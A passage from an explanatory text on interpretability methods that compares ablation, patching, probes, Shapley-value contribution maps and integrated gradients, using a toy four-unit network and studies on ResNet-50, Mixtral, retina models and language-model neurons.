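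The researchers compared predictions from gradients and probes on sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. When they ablated single features that had some effect on the output, gradients correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while probes did so in 17% to 35%.

The scoring counts a prediction of no change as wrong, so a success rate below one half does not show that the probes systematically predict the wrong direction. The probes read only the last position in the prompt, and many features are active only at earlier positions, so the probes often predicted no change. Letting them read an average over positions fixed most of this problem, though they still overestimated the effects overall. For small pushes, the typical probe coefficient was over a hundred times the real effect, while the gradient estimate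 was almost exactly right.

A statistical importance score can also misjudge which features most affect the output. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Ablating the feature that the score ranked first barely changed this, whereas ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

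Gradients can mispredict the effect of a large change to a feature. Guo and colleagues studied one layer in each model and pushed features to five times their highest observed activation. For most features, the real effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half. Gradients can also miss redundant units such as u1 and u2, as in attribution patching.

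## Mapping each unit's contribution across inputs

Zeroing u4 in the four-unit network raises the margin on one input and lowers it by the same amount on the other, so its average effect is zero. A contribution map avoids this cancellation by recording a signed value for each unit on each input. Researchers compute these values by ablating many combinations of units or by adding up gradients.

### What drives a unit and what it drives

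Neuroscientists often start studying a cell's function by finding its receptive field, the stimuli that make it fire. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) showed in *Network model of shape-from-shading* that this can be misleading. They trained a small network to work out a surface's curvature from the shading in an image. Its hidden units developed receptive fields much like those of visual cortex cells that neuroscientists commonly took for bar and edge detectors, even though the network's task was to report curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski argued that understanding such a unit's function also requires knowing its projective field, the effect it has on the next stage.

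Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* that a unit's contribution combines its receptive field and its projective field. In the simplest case, the output is a weighted sum of the units' activations, and each unit contributes its activation, which reflects its receptive field, times its weight, which reflects its projective field. For example, a unit with an activation of 3 and a weight of −2 contributes −6.

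In a deeper network, the projective field also changes with the input, because later units may be inactive or saturated. Raising u1 from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the score if u2 is 0 and nothing if u2 is 1. Unit u3 has the same receptive field as u1, but its projective field is empty, so it never contributes to the score.

### Averaging over many lesions

Because the effect of u1 depends on whether u2 is present, no single ablation gives a fair measure of what u1 contributes. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to this kind of problem in the 1950s, when he worked out how to divide the gains from a joint effort among its participants. Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis applies his solution to the units of a network:

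1. Put the units in a random order.
2. Start with all of them removed and restore them one at a time in that order, running the network after each step.
3. Record how much the output changes when each unit returns.
4. Repeat with other orders, and average the changes for each unit.

With n units, the exact contribution of unit i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))],

where the sum runs over all n! orders R, Sᵢ(R) is the set of units that come before i in that order, and v(S) is the output when only the units in S are intact. The contributions always add up to the difference between the full network's output and the output with every unit removed. A unit that never changes the output gets zero, and two units that are interchangeable get equal values.

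The output v can be a single number, such as a logit or an accuracy score, or it can have many values, such as the pixels of an image. For an image, a researcher can do the subtraction separately for each pixel, which gives every unit its own image of contributions. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) call this a Shapley mode in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*

In the four-unit network, let v be the score and let removal mean setting a unit to 0. When a = 1, restoring u1 adds 2 to the score in the half of the 24 possible orders where u1 comes before u2. In the other half, u2 has already brought the sum to the cap, so u1 adds nothing. Units u1 and u2 therefore each contribute +1 on average. Unit u3 contributes 0 and u4 contributes −1, so the contributions add up to the network's score of +1. When a = 0, u1, u2 and u3 are already 0 and contribute nothing, while u4 again contributes −1.

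The map for u4 is different if v is the margin, because the margin is −s when the right answer is "0". Its contribution is then −1 when a = 1 and +1 when a = 0. The average at the start of this section was zero because u4 always pushes towards "0", which helps when a = 0 and hurts when a = 1.

Large networks have too many orders to go through, since even 256 units give a number of orders with 507 digits. Researchers therefore draw a random sample of orders, which gives the right answer on average. Restoring u1 on a = 1 adds either 2 or 0 with equal chance, so an estimate from 1,000 random orders has a standard error of about 0.03.

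### When activity does not reveal contribution

Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) used this analysis in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* to test how much a unit's activity reveals about its contribution. They first fed 30 sine waves into one artificial neuron. When the neuron added the waves, each wave's contribution was the wave itself, and when the neuron doubled the sum, each contribution doubled.

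They then passed the sum through the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The contributions no longer had a simple relationship to the waves, because the effect of each wave depended on the others at that moment. With two inputs, for example, an input of 1 contributes 0.76 if the other is 0, but only 0.48 if the other is also 1.

The main experiment used an echo state network with 36 hidden units that had learned to continue a chaotic series of numbers. In an echo state network, only the output layer learns, and the connections between hidden units stay fixed. Fakhar and colleagues computed each unit's contribution to the output at every time step. Unit 32 contributed considerably even though it was almost silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007.

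A unit's contribution can differ from its activity partly because the output layer multiplies the activity by a weight, and a large weight can amplify a faint signal. The unit with the largest weight had relatively large swings in its contribution and small ones in its activity, and the unit with the smallest weight showed the reverse. But multiplying by a constant only rescales or inverts a signal, so the weights alone would leave each unit's contribution perfectly correlated with its activity, positively or negatively. The correlations actually varied widely between units, and some were about zero. Fakhar and colleagues attribute this to interactions between the hidden units, which change when some of the units are missing.

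The researchers retrained the output layer after each ablation to keep the damaged networks stable, which complicates this reading. A unit's value therefore depends partly on how well the remaining units can perform with new weights, not only on what the unit does in the original network. The toy examples don't have this problem, and they are enough to show that a unit's activity may not match its contribution.

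### Digits, experts and faces

Dixit and colleagues applied Shapley analysis to networks of very different sizes. The smallest had a hidden layer of up to 200 neurons and recognised handwritten digits. They trained some copies of this network normally and others with a penalty on large weights, then computed each neuron's contribution to accuracy on each digit.

In the 200-neuron networks trained with a penalty, removing the 40 neurons with the largest contributions reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. In the networks trained without a penalty, accuracy was still 50% after the top 40 were removed. The penalty had concentrated the computation in a few neurons, many of which contributed to several digits. Without it, the computation was more spread out, and some neurons improved accuracy on certain digits but reduced it on others, which overall accuracy would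 not show.

The contributions also showed how similarly the network processed two digits. Pairs that look alike, such as 4 and 9, depended on mostly the same neurons. In some networks, the size of a neuron's weights was a poor substitute for its contribution. The two were closely correlated in networks with a penalty, but had almost no correlation in networks with no penalty and about 50 neurons, just enough for the task.

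The largest model was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight experts each, or 256 in all. It uses two experts per layer for each token. Dixit and colleagues estimated every expert's contribution to nine tasks, using 1,000 random orders. Three tasks were arithmetic, five involved identifying the language of a sentence, and one asked for countries' capitals. In the first six layers, the same experts tended to matter for all nine tasks. In later layers, the contributions were similar for tasks of the same kind but much less similar across kinds.

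They then tested the ranking for arithmetic on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, of which the intact model solved about 65%. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest contributions lowered accuracy by 14 points. Removing the most important expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 lowered it to zero. It is reassuring that the ranking, which came from sums with large numbers, carried over to word problems.

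The fall to zero may reflect general damage rather than a loss of mathematical ability, so it doesn't show that those 40 experts specialise in maths. Some early experts matter for every task. Removing just one of them, near the start of the model, lowered average accuracy across the original tasks by 16%, and the top 40 probably include several like it.

The bottom of the ranking was not entirely reliable either. Removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved accuracy on GSM8K, but removing the lowest five reduced it by about 4%. An expert that contributes little to one set of tasks may still be useful in another.

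For the pixel-by-pixel version, Dixit and colleagues trained a network with 1,987 filters to generate faces, and computed each filter's contribution to every pixel in 32 generated faces. Filters in the first layer affected large features of the face, and those in later layers affected edges and textures, down to the last layer's three filters, one each for red, green and blue. This order is roughly the reverse of an image classifier's, where early layers handle edges and later ones handle whole objects, as expected for a network that starts with an abstract code and ends with pixels.

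The researchers grouped filters with similar maps and removed whole groups. Removing a group for brown hair made the hair blond, and removing one for teeth turned an open smile into a closed-lip one. When they removed the groups for teeth and eyes together, the network generated a dark patch where the eyes should have been. These selected examples don't show how often the method succeeds, but they illustrate an advantage of keeping a value for each pixel. A single image-quality score might hardly have changed when the hair did, and it would not have shown what the filters were for.

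### Integrated gradients for hidden units

Gradients can produce a contribution map with far fewer runs. The quickest method multiplies a unit's activation by its gradient. Like attribution patching, it fails when the later computation is saturated, so when a = 1 it assigns u1 and u2 zero contribution, even though the answer depends on them.

Integrated gradients avoids this by following the unit all the way from a baseline to its actual activation:

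contribution of unit j = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ)(dhⱼ/dα) dα.

Here y is the output, hⱼ is the unit's activation, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The method multiplies the change in the activation at each small step by the gradient at that point, then adds up the results. When a = 1, u1 and u2 each contribute +1, the same as their Shapley values.

| Method | Input a | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | Sum | Actual score |
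|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, or integrated gradients from zero | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Shapley, or integrated gradients from zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Activation times gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The sums in the table illustrate a general property of integrated gradients called completeness. The contributions of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, provided that the input affects the output only through that layer. Activation times gradient does not guarantee this. On a = 1, its contributions sum to −1, while the network's output is +1.

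Shapley values and integrated gradients are not guaranteed to agree. Shapley analysis switches units fully on or off in every possible combination, while integrated gradients changes them all together along one path. Melander and colleagues describe two such paths. One moves the hidden units in a straight line from their baseline values. The other gradually turns a baseline image into the real one, and the hidden units change in response. They favour the second because it also divides each unit's contribution among the pixels of the image.

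### Contribution decomposition in image networks

A map with thousands of units and images is hard for anyone to read, so Melander and colleagues look for groups of units that contribute together. They call the method contribution decomposition, or CODEC, and tested it mainly on ResNet-50, the network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. It works as follows:

1. Choose one number to explain. For ResNet-50, this was the logit of the class that the network ranked highest.
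2. Compute each hidden unit's contribution to that number with integrated gradients, using 10 steps.
3. Add up the contributions at all positions in a channel, which leaves one value per channel and image. With 50,000 photographs, the result is a large table for each block of the network.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the table from a limited number of patterns, called modes. Each mode is a list of channel weights, and each photograph activates only a few modes.
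5. Trace a mode's contribution back to the pixels, counting only the gradients that pass through the mode's channels.

Contributions were sparser than activations throughout the network, and became sparser still with depth. A photograph might activate many channels, but fewer of them affected the decision. The sign of a contribution also shows whether a channel supports a class or counts against it, which activations alone can't show because ResNet-50 sets negative activations to zero. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions in the image tended to have large negative ones at others. In later layers, a channel's positive and negative contributions varied more independently.

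To compare contributions with activations, Melander and colleagues trained a second set of autoencoders on the activations. The autoencoders explained 85% of the variance in contributions and 84% in activations. Contribution modes corresponded more closely to the thousand image classes than activation modes did, especially in the middle layers, even though the autoencoders were trained without class labels.

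In a stronger test, the researchers found the mode most correlated with each class and ablated the channels with the largest weights in that mode. When the modes came from contributions rather than activations, they needed to ablate fewer channels to stop the network recognising the class, and accuracy on other classes fell less. Ablating 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders while leaving other classes mostly intact.

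Melander and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only the selected channels. The network still labelled black widows correctly but failed on everything else. They count this as evidence that the channels are sufficient for recognising the spider. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that labelled every photograph "black widow" would produce the same result. The ablations don't have this weakness, and they are good evidence that contributions identify the relevant channels better than activations do.

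When traced back to the image, modes often corresponded to parts of a scene rather than whole objects. In a middle layer, two modes that correlated with violins picked out features such as shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other classes. This fits the idea that middle layers assemble objects from shared parts, though the evidence is limited to a few examples.

The researchers also tried the method on ViT-B, a transformer that divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens. Here, activation modes from the residual stream were *more* correlated with the classes than contribution modes were. But in the deeper half of the network, ablating the channels of an activation mode hurt other classes more than the class it was supposed to represent. Some of the most active channels may carry information about a class while lowering the network's score for it. Choosing channels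 by contribution worked better, though less well than in ResNet-50. There was little sign that individual attention heads specialised, since contributions were hardly more concentrated in particular heads than in random groups of the same size.

### Receptive fields that change from moment to moment

Melander and colleagues then returned to the field the idea came from and analysed models of the retina. These are small convolutional networks that predict how ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, respond to natural scenes. Earlier work had shown that the models' hidden units behave much like interneurons in the retina, even though the models were not fitted to interneuron recordings. Each model had eight channels in each of its first two layers and predicted the responses of between 4 and 17 ganglion cells.

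A retina has no top class to explain, so the researchers used the surprisal of the cells' joint response, −log₂ P, which is large for unusual responses. They found modes that drove the ganglion cells at different times. They also computed each cell's instantaneous receptive field, the gradient of its response with respect to the image at each moment. When several modes drove a cell together, the shape of this field depended on which modes they were. Sometimes it had the classic excitatory centre and inhibitory surround, and sometimes it was a stripe or a texture.

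A single receptive field averaged over many scenes would blur these together. The finding is about a model, and experiments on retinas would have to establish whether real interneurons combine in the same groups. The models at least predict which interneurons to look at and when.

### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Contribution estimates can also show whether a model uses the same units for different tasks. In the human brain, separate networks of regions support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar division in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

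They assembled 46 tasks from the four domains and paired each problem with an alternative that has a different answer, such as 86 + 15 with 86 + 16. They scored each MLP neuron with attribution patching, which multiplies the neuron's activation, measured relative to its activation on the alternative problem, by the gradient. For each task, they summed each neuron's scores over all the problems and selected the top 0.1% of neurons, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

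The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both of their lists of top neurons divided by the number on either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, and grouping the tasks by overlap alone came close to recovering the four domains. The separation between domains is only partial, however. An overlap of 12.9% means that two lists share about 23% of their members, so most of a task's top neurons are not on the list of another task from the same domain. Lists for tasks in different domains share about 6%, far above the 0.1% expected from random lists.

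Han and colleagues next tested whether the neurons affect the model's accuracy. While the model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of the top neurons for a different task with the values from the alternative problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were from the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not.

| Domain of the replaced neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
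|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning weighs heavily in the overall average because it has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Weighting each domain equally would reduce the within-domain loss from 25.9 to about 19 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The evidence for a double dissociation is strongest between language and the other domains, since replacing language neurons barely affected reasoning and vice versa.

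The size of the losses also depends on the replacement values. Values from the alternative problem point the model to a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, they lowered accuracy on formal reasoning by 32.9 points, while replacing the same neurons with their means lowered it by only 8.0 and zeroing them by 6.2. The contrast between domains, on which the argument rests, appeared with all three methods. It also held when more neurons were selected, though it weakened. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them.

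Han and colleagues tested whether similar wording could explain why tasks in the same domain share neurons. They tried to recover the four domains from the similarity of the prompts, using several measures, and the best did only about half as well as neuron overlap. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but fails at nearly all the others. GPT-2 showed some separation between language and everything else, but little among the kinds of reasoning. So the choice of problems doesn't by itself produce the result.

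These controls don't account for similarities between answers. The researchers scored neurons at the last position in the prompt, just before the model responds, and tasks in the same domain often call for similar responses, such as numbers for all the arithmetic tasks. Some of the shared neurons might just promote a type of answer. The comparison with the brain also needs care, because Han and colleagues assigned many tasks to a domain on theoretical grounds, without scans of people doing those tasks. The models also don't have separate regions for the four domains, and the neurons for different kinds of reasoning are mostly in the same middle and late layers.

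### The choice of baseline

Each unit's contribution is relative to a baseline, the value that represents the unit's absence. The choice of baseline therefore matters as much here as in ablation. If each unit's baseline is its mean, u4 contributes nothing on either input.

The change for u1 and u2 is more surprising. With a baseline of zero, they contributed only when a = 1, but with the mean as the baseline, they contribute only when a = 0. When a = 1, they rise from their mean of 0.5 to 1, but their sum was already at the cap, so they contribute nothing. When a = 0, they fall from 0.5 to 0, and each contributes −1.

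Neither map is wrong: the one from zero accounts for the score's difference from 0, the score with every unit silent, and the one from the mean accounts for its difference from +1, the score with every unit at its average. Gradually changing the input from 0 to 1, as in the path Melander and colleagues favour, gives another map for a = 1. Units u1 and u2 contribute +1 each, and u4 contributes nothing because it stays at 1 throughout. These contributions add up to 2, the difference between the scores on the two inputs.

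A contrasting prompt is often the most useful baseline for a language model, because it determines what the contributions have to explain. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses one to divide an attention head's importance among its queries, keys and values. Each of the three can carry information from either the original prompt or the contrasting one. That gives only eight combinations, so the paper can calculate the Shapley values exactly. They add up to the difference between the head with all its original information and the head with none of it. Anything the two prompts share cancels out, as it does in patching.

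### Interactions that an average hides

Shapley values account for interactions between units but don't show what those interactions are. Three versions of the four-unit network give the same score on every ordinary input. In the original, either u1 or u2 is enough. In the second, their effects add up, and in the third, the network needs both. Shapley analysis and integrated gradients both assign u1 a contribution of +1 on a = 1 in all three versions, but removing u1 has a different effect in each.

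| Formula for the score | Contribution of u1 when a = 1 | Score when a = 1 after zeroing u1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2·min(1, u1 + u2) − u4 | +1 | +1 |
| u1 + u2 − u4 | +1 | 0 |
| 2·max(0, u1 + u2 − 1) − u4 | +1 | −1 |

The contribution map alone doesn't show which units are redundant and which cooperate, or what ablating a single unit will do. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest also analysing pairs of units. The data for this may already exist, since Shapley analysis tests many combinations of units before averaging the results.

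Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, keep more of this information. They reverse the usual inference of an ablation study by estimating which units were probably intact, given that the network succeeded. They assign each combination of intact and removed units, called a mask, a probability proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the network's accuracy under that mask. A unit that the task depends on will be intact in nearly all the probable masks, while an irrelevant unit will be intact in about half of them.

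A simplified version for the four-unit network counts only the masks that leave both answers right, which six of the 16 do. Unit u4 is intact in all six, u1 and u2 in four each, and u3 in three. Nam and colleagues define importance as 1 − H, where H is the uncertainty in bits about whether the unit is intact. This gives 1 for u4, 0.08 for u1 and u2, and 0 for u3. The ranking differs from the Shapley one because this score measures how far success depends on each unit, and the network can lose either u1 or u2, but not u4, and still get both answers right.

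They applied the method to a small network that answers 36 kinds of question about 350 animals, such as what category an elephant belongs to. The network represents the kind of question with 24 units. A unit's activation correlated with its importance (0.66), but many highly active units had little importance. Fakhar and colleagues found a similar result with a different method.

The full distribution over masks also contains the interactions between units. If the units were independent, the uncertainty about the whole mask would equal the sum of the uncertainties about the individual units. Dependence between units makes it fall below that sum. In the animal network, the shortfall averaged 4.6%, from which Nam and colleagues conclude that the units work mostly independently. That conclusion may be premature, because a low average is compatible with strong dependence between a few units.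 In the four-unit network, u1 and u2 can replace each other completely, and the shortfall is still only 9%.

### The cost of a full map

Testing combinations takes a lot of computation. The Shapley analysis of Mixtral's 256 experts took almost nine days on one high-end GPU, even with the model compressed to run faster. Nam and colleagues needed nearly 100 hours of processor time to test all 16.8 million masks of their 24 units on 36 tasks. Each additional unit doubles the number of masks, so they also trained a second network to generate probable masks, which needed about 1% of the computation. It closely reproduced the exact distribution, though the small differences were too large to be sampling error.

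Considering only pairs of units also saves time. If units interacted only in pairs, a unit's Shapley value would be its effect when added to an otherwise empty network, plus half of its interaction with every other unit. For u1 on a = 1, this gives 2 + ½ × (−2) = 1, which is correct. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a pairwise approximation to rank the 704 attention heads of TinyLlama, a small language model, on 500 school maths problems. The most important heads were mainly in layers 8 to 16 of 22. The approximation would miss a function that three heads can each perform alone, because the overlap among all three doesn't reduce to overlaps between pairs.

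Gradient methods need no combinations. Melander and colleagues computed contributions for 50,000 photographs in all 16 blocks of ResNet-50 in 4.1 hours with integrated gradients, and in 1.3 hours with a version of activation times gradient. On Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, a prompt of 128 tokens took about 8 seconds with integrated gradients and 0.7 seconds with the quicker method. They measured only running time on the language model and did not look for modes in it.

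## Why the methods disagree, and what each can show

The results for the four-unit network look contradictory side by side. In the table, ablation effects are average losses of margin over the two inputs, patching effects are changes in the score, and contributions are Shapley values measured from zero.

| Method | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probe accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
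| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Restoring patch (a = 1 into a = 0) | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Disrupting patch (a = 0 into a = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution when a = 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Contribution when a = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Zero ablation gives 0 for all four units, for three unrelated reasons. Units u1 and u2 cover for each other, nothing uses u3, and zeroing u4 helps on one input as much as it hurts on the other. The remaining disagreements have short explanations too:

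- Probes do as well on u3 as on u1 because both units copy the input, but only u1 responds to patching because the score multiplies u3 by zero.
- Mean ablation detects u1 and zero ablation doesn't, because the mean inserts half a signal on an input where there should be none.
- A restoring patch on u1 flips the answer and a disrupting patch does nothing, because one active unit is enough to raise the score but both must be silent to lower it.
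- Probes and patches find nothing in u4 because it never varies, yet it contributes to every score because it sets the threshold.
- The restoring effect of u1 is 2 and its contribution is only 1, because Shapley averaging divides the 2 points between two interchangeable units.

All of these numbers are correct. They conflict only if somebody reads them as measurements of a single quantity called importance.

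### Differences and levels

Patching and ablation can disagree even in a network with no redundancy and no self-repair. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, by Abdallah Khemais, proves this for networks whose score is a weighted sum of their units. Let β be a unit's weight in the score and α its activation. Then Khemais shows that

change from patching = β(α_source − α_base),

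change from zeroing = −β·α_base.

The effect of patching depends on how much a unit's activation differs between two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on its activation on one of them, so either effect can be large when the other is zero. Unit u4 has a weight of −1 and an activation of 1 on both inputs, so patching changes the score by −1 × (1 − 1) = 0 and zeroing raises it by 1. If a unit is 0 on the base and 1 on the source, patching changes the score by its weight β and zeroing it on the base has no effect.

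The formula fails for u1 and u2 separately because the cap makes each unit's effective weight depend on the other's activation. The restoring patch on u1 implies a weight of 2, and the disrupting patch implies a weight of 0. The formula does hold if we treat the pair as one unit with an activation of min(1, u1 + u2) and a weight of 2.

Khemais also constructs a case in which every patch flips the answer and no single ablation does. Suppose two units each have a weight of 1 and an activation of −0.5 on the base and 1 on the source, and the base score is −1. Patching either unit raises the score to +0.5, which flips the answer. Zeroing either unit raises it only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Someone who saw only these results might suspect that each unit backs up the other, although neither responds to the other's loss.

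To see whether trained networks behave this way, Khemais taught small transformers to look up values in a list of key–value pairs. A marker told the network whether the query contained the key itself or a stand-in that it first had to translate back into the key. In one network, patching the output of the first layer's MLP between the two kinds of query closed a median of 104.3% of the gap between them and flipped the answer in 85% of cases. With the same MLP ablated, the network still got 57% of answers right. The theory allows for such a difference between patching and ablation but doesn't predict its size. The ablation method could also have contributed, because it removed only the main directions along which the two kinds of query differ and may have left some of the signal intact.

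A second network shows how misleading a pair of ablations can be. Removing one attention head made the network treat 93% of plain keys as stand-ins, while it still handled 96% of real stand-ins correctly. Removing both that head and the MLP in its layer reversed the failure: the network treated 98% of stand-ins as plain keys and got nearly all plain keys right. This is a double dissociation by the usual criteria, even though the second ablation includes the first. The pattern would rule out an additive network if both ablations symmetrically removed the whole distinction between the two kinds of query, but Khemais's measurements show that the larger one did not.

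The additive model also becomes less accurate the more that removing one component changes another's output. In the first 14 ablations Khemais examined, a range of values for this interaction seemed to separate the cases the model predicted well from the rest, but nine of 39 ablations in a later test didn't fit that pattern. The rank correlation between interaction and accuracy remained strong, at −0.83, but there is no known cutoff below which the model is safe to use. All of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks.

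### What a positive and a null result support

| Method | Claim that a positive result supports | What a null result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning measure or probe | The property is decodable from the unit | The unit may hold the property in a form this measure can't read |
| Ablation | The network needs the unit on these inputs, given this stand-in value | Other units may cover for it, or gains and losses may cancel |
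| Restoring patch | Changing this unit is sufficient to change the output | The output may need several units to change together |
| Disrupting patch | The network needs what the unit carries about the difference between the inputs | Another unit may carry the same information |
| Erasure | The network depends on what the erasure removed | The network may use a form of the property that the erasure missed |
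| Contribution map | The unit raises or lowers the output on particular inputs | The unit may contribute relative to a different baseline |

A null result from patching has one further explanation, which is that the two inputs may not differ in anything the unit carries.

"Sufficient" has a second meaning besides the one in the table. Barez and colleagues call a circuit sufficient if the model still shows the behaviour after a researcher replaces everything outside the circuit. They report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

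The two meanings of "sufficient" give different answers for u1. A restoring patch on u1 flips the answer, so u1 is sufficient in the table's sense. But keeping u1 and zeroing the other three units produces a tie on a = 0. The network also needs u4 to get both answers right.

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing any circuit with random sets of the same size, and also testing whether its effect is specific. A head that every task needs can pass tests of necessity and sufficiency for verb agreement even if little of what it does is specific to verbs. They define specificity as the size of the circuit's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If ablating a head lowers the margin by 2 on verb agreement and by 1 on each of two unrelated tasks, its specificity is 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5.

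### What each method costs

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Studying all of them on 1,000 inputs, or 1,000 pairs of inputs, takes roughly the following number of runs:

| Method | Forward runs | What the researcher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on each head | 1,000 | Labels for the property |
| Ablation of each head | 145,000 | Right answers, unless the measure is change from the intact output |
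| Ablation of each pair of heads | 10.3 million | The same |
| Patching each head in one direction | 146,000 | 1,000 matched pairs |
| Attribution patching | 2,000, plus 1,000 backward passes | 1,000 matched pairs |
| Integrated gradients with 10 steps | 10,000, plus 10,000 backward passes | A baseline |
| Shapley values with 1,000 orders | 144 million | A baseline |

Probes take little compute because one set of saved activations can be reused for every head and property, but labeling the inputs may cost more than the computing. Patching uses matched pairs of inputs, which are easy to write for grammar, where changing "key" to "keys" changes little else. They are much harder to write for a property such as whether a speaker is lying, so patching studies tend to use short sentences built from templates.

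Because the methods need different amounts of compute, it makes sense to screen many units with a method that needs little and then test the ones that pass with a method that needs more. However, a gradient-based screen can discard redundant units such as u1 and u2.

### Trials on systems with known workings

To find out whether a method gives correct results, researchers need to try it on a system that somebody already understands. Jonas and Kording therefore chose a processor from early Apple, Atari and Commodore machines for their lesion study. Other engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections, so a simulation could reproduce the state of every transistor and wire.

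Jonas and Kording could also judge success against the account of a processor that computer engineering students learn. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to combine numbers held in registers. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. The researchers then applied the standard methods of neuroscience, including analysis of the wiring, lesions, tuning curves and correlations between transistors, to see whether these would reveal any of this structure.

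"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a simulated chip whose workings were already known, and the methods mostly failed to explain how it works. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one. Lesions singled out 385 transistors that mattered for some games and not others, but none of them is specialised for a game. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure.

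Jonas and Kording's study is strong evidence that lesions and recordings alone don't reveal an algorithm. It is weaker evidence about patching, because they did not take a value from one run, insert it into another and compare the result with the prediction of a stated hypothesis. A processor also has much less redundancy than a brain. Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* recommends testing the tools of neuroscience on artificial neural networks.

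Researchers can test these methods on artificial networks whose workings they already know. Millière and Buckner describe RASP, a programming language whose basic operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A compiler can turn a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out, so researchers know what each part does. Other researchers have trained transformers under constraints that let them convert the trained network into readable code. A method should at least succeed on such networks, but that may not be enough, because a compiled program is probably tidier than anything ordinary training produces, and a method could depend on that tidiness.

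The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) instead uses ordinary language models and scores methods by intervening on those models. It covers four tasks and five models, in two tracks. In the circuit track, methods must identify the components and connections that matter most for a task. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), each method submits circuits of several sizes, and its score is the area under a curve that plots how faithfully the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour against their size. Attribution patching and methods that learn which parts to mask did best.

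The other track tests how well methods locate a variable, such as an intermediate result, within a model's activations. The benchmark changes the variable at the location a method finds and checks whether the output changes as expected. Distributed alignment search, which learns from examples of the variable, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons, which fits their mixed record as inputs to probes.

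Entries in the 2025 shared task improved on these results. For circuits, combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects helped. For variables, non-linear maps brought substantial gains, but these need an extra check because such maps can also reach high interchange accuracy on networks that have learned nothing. Since no one knows the true circuits in these models, a high score in either track shows that an explanation predicts the effects of interventions well, but not that it is the only explanation that would.

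### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis tested many brain locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared, by chance, to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that AI interpretability has the same problem.

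One demonstration used a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in the model's activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. In other studies, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

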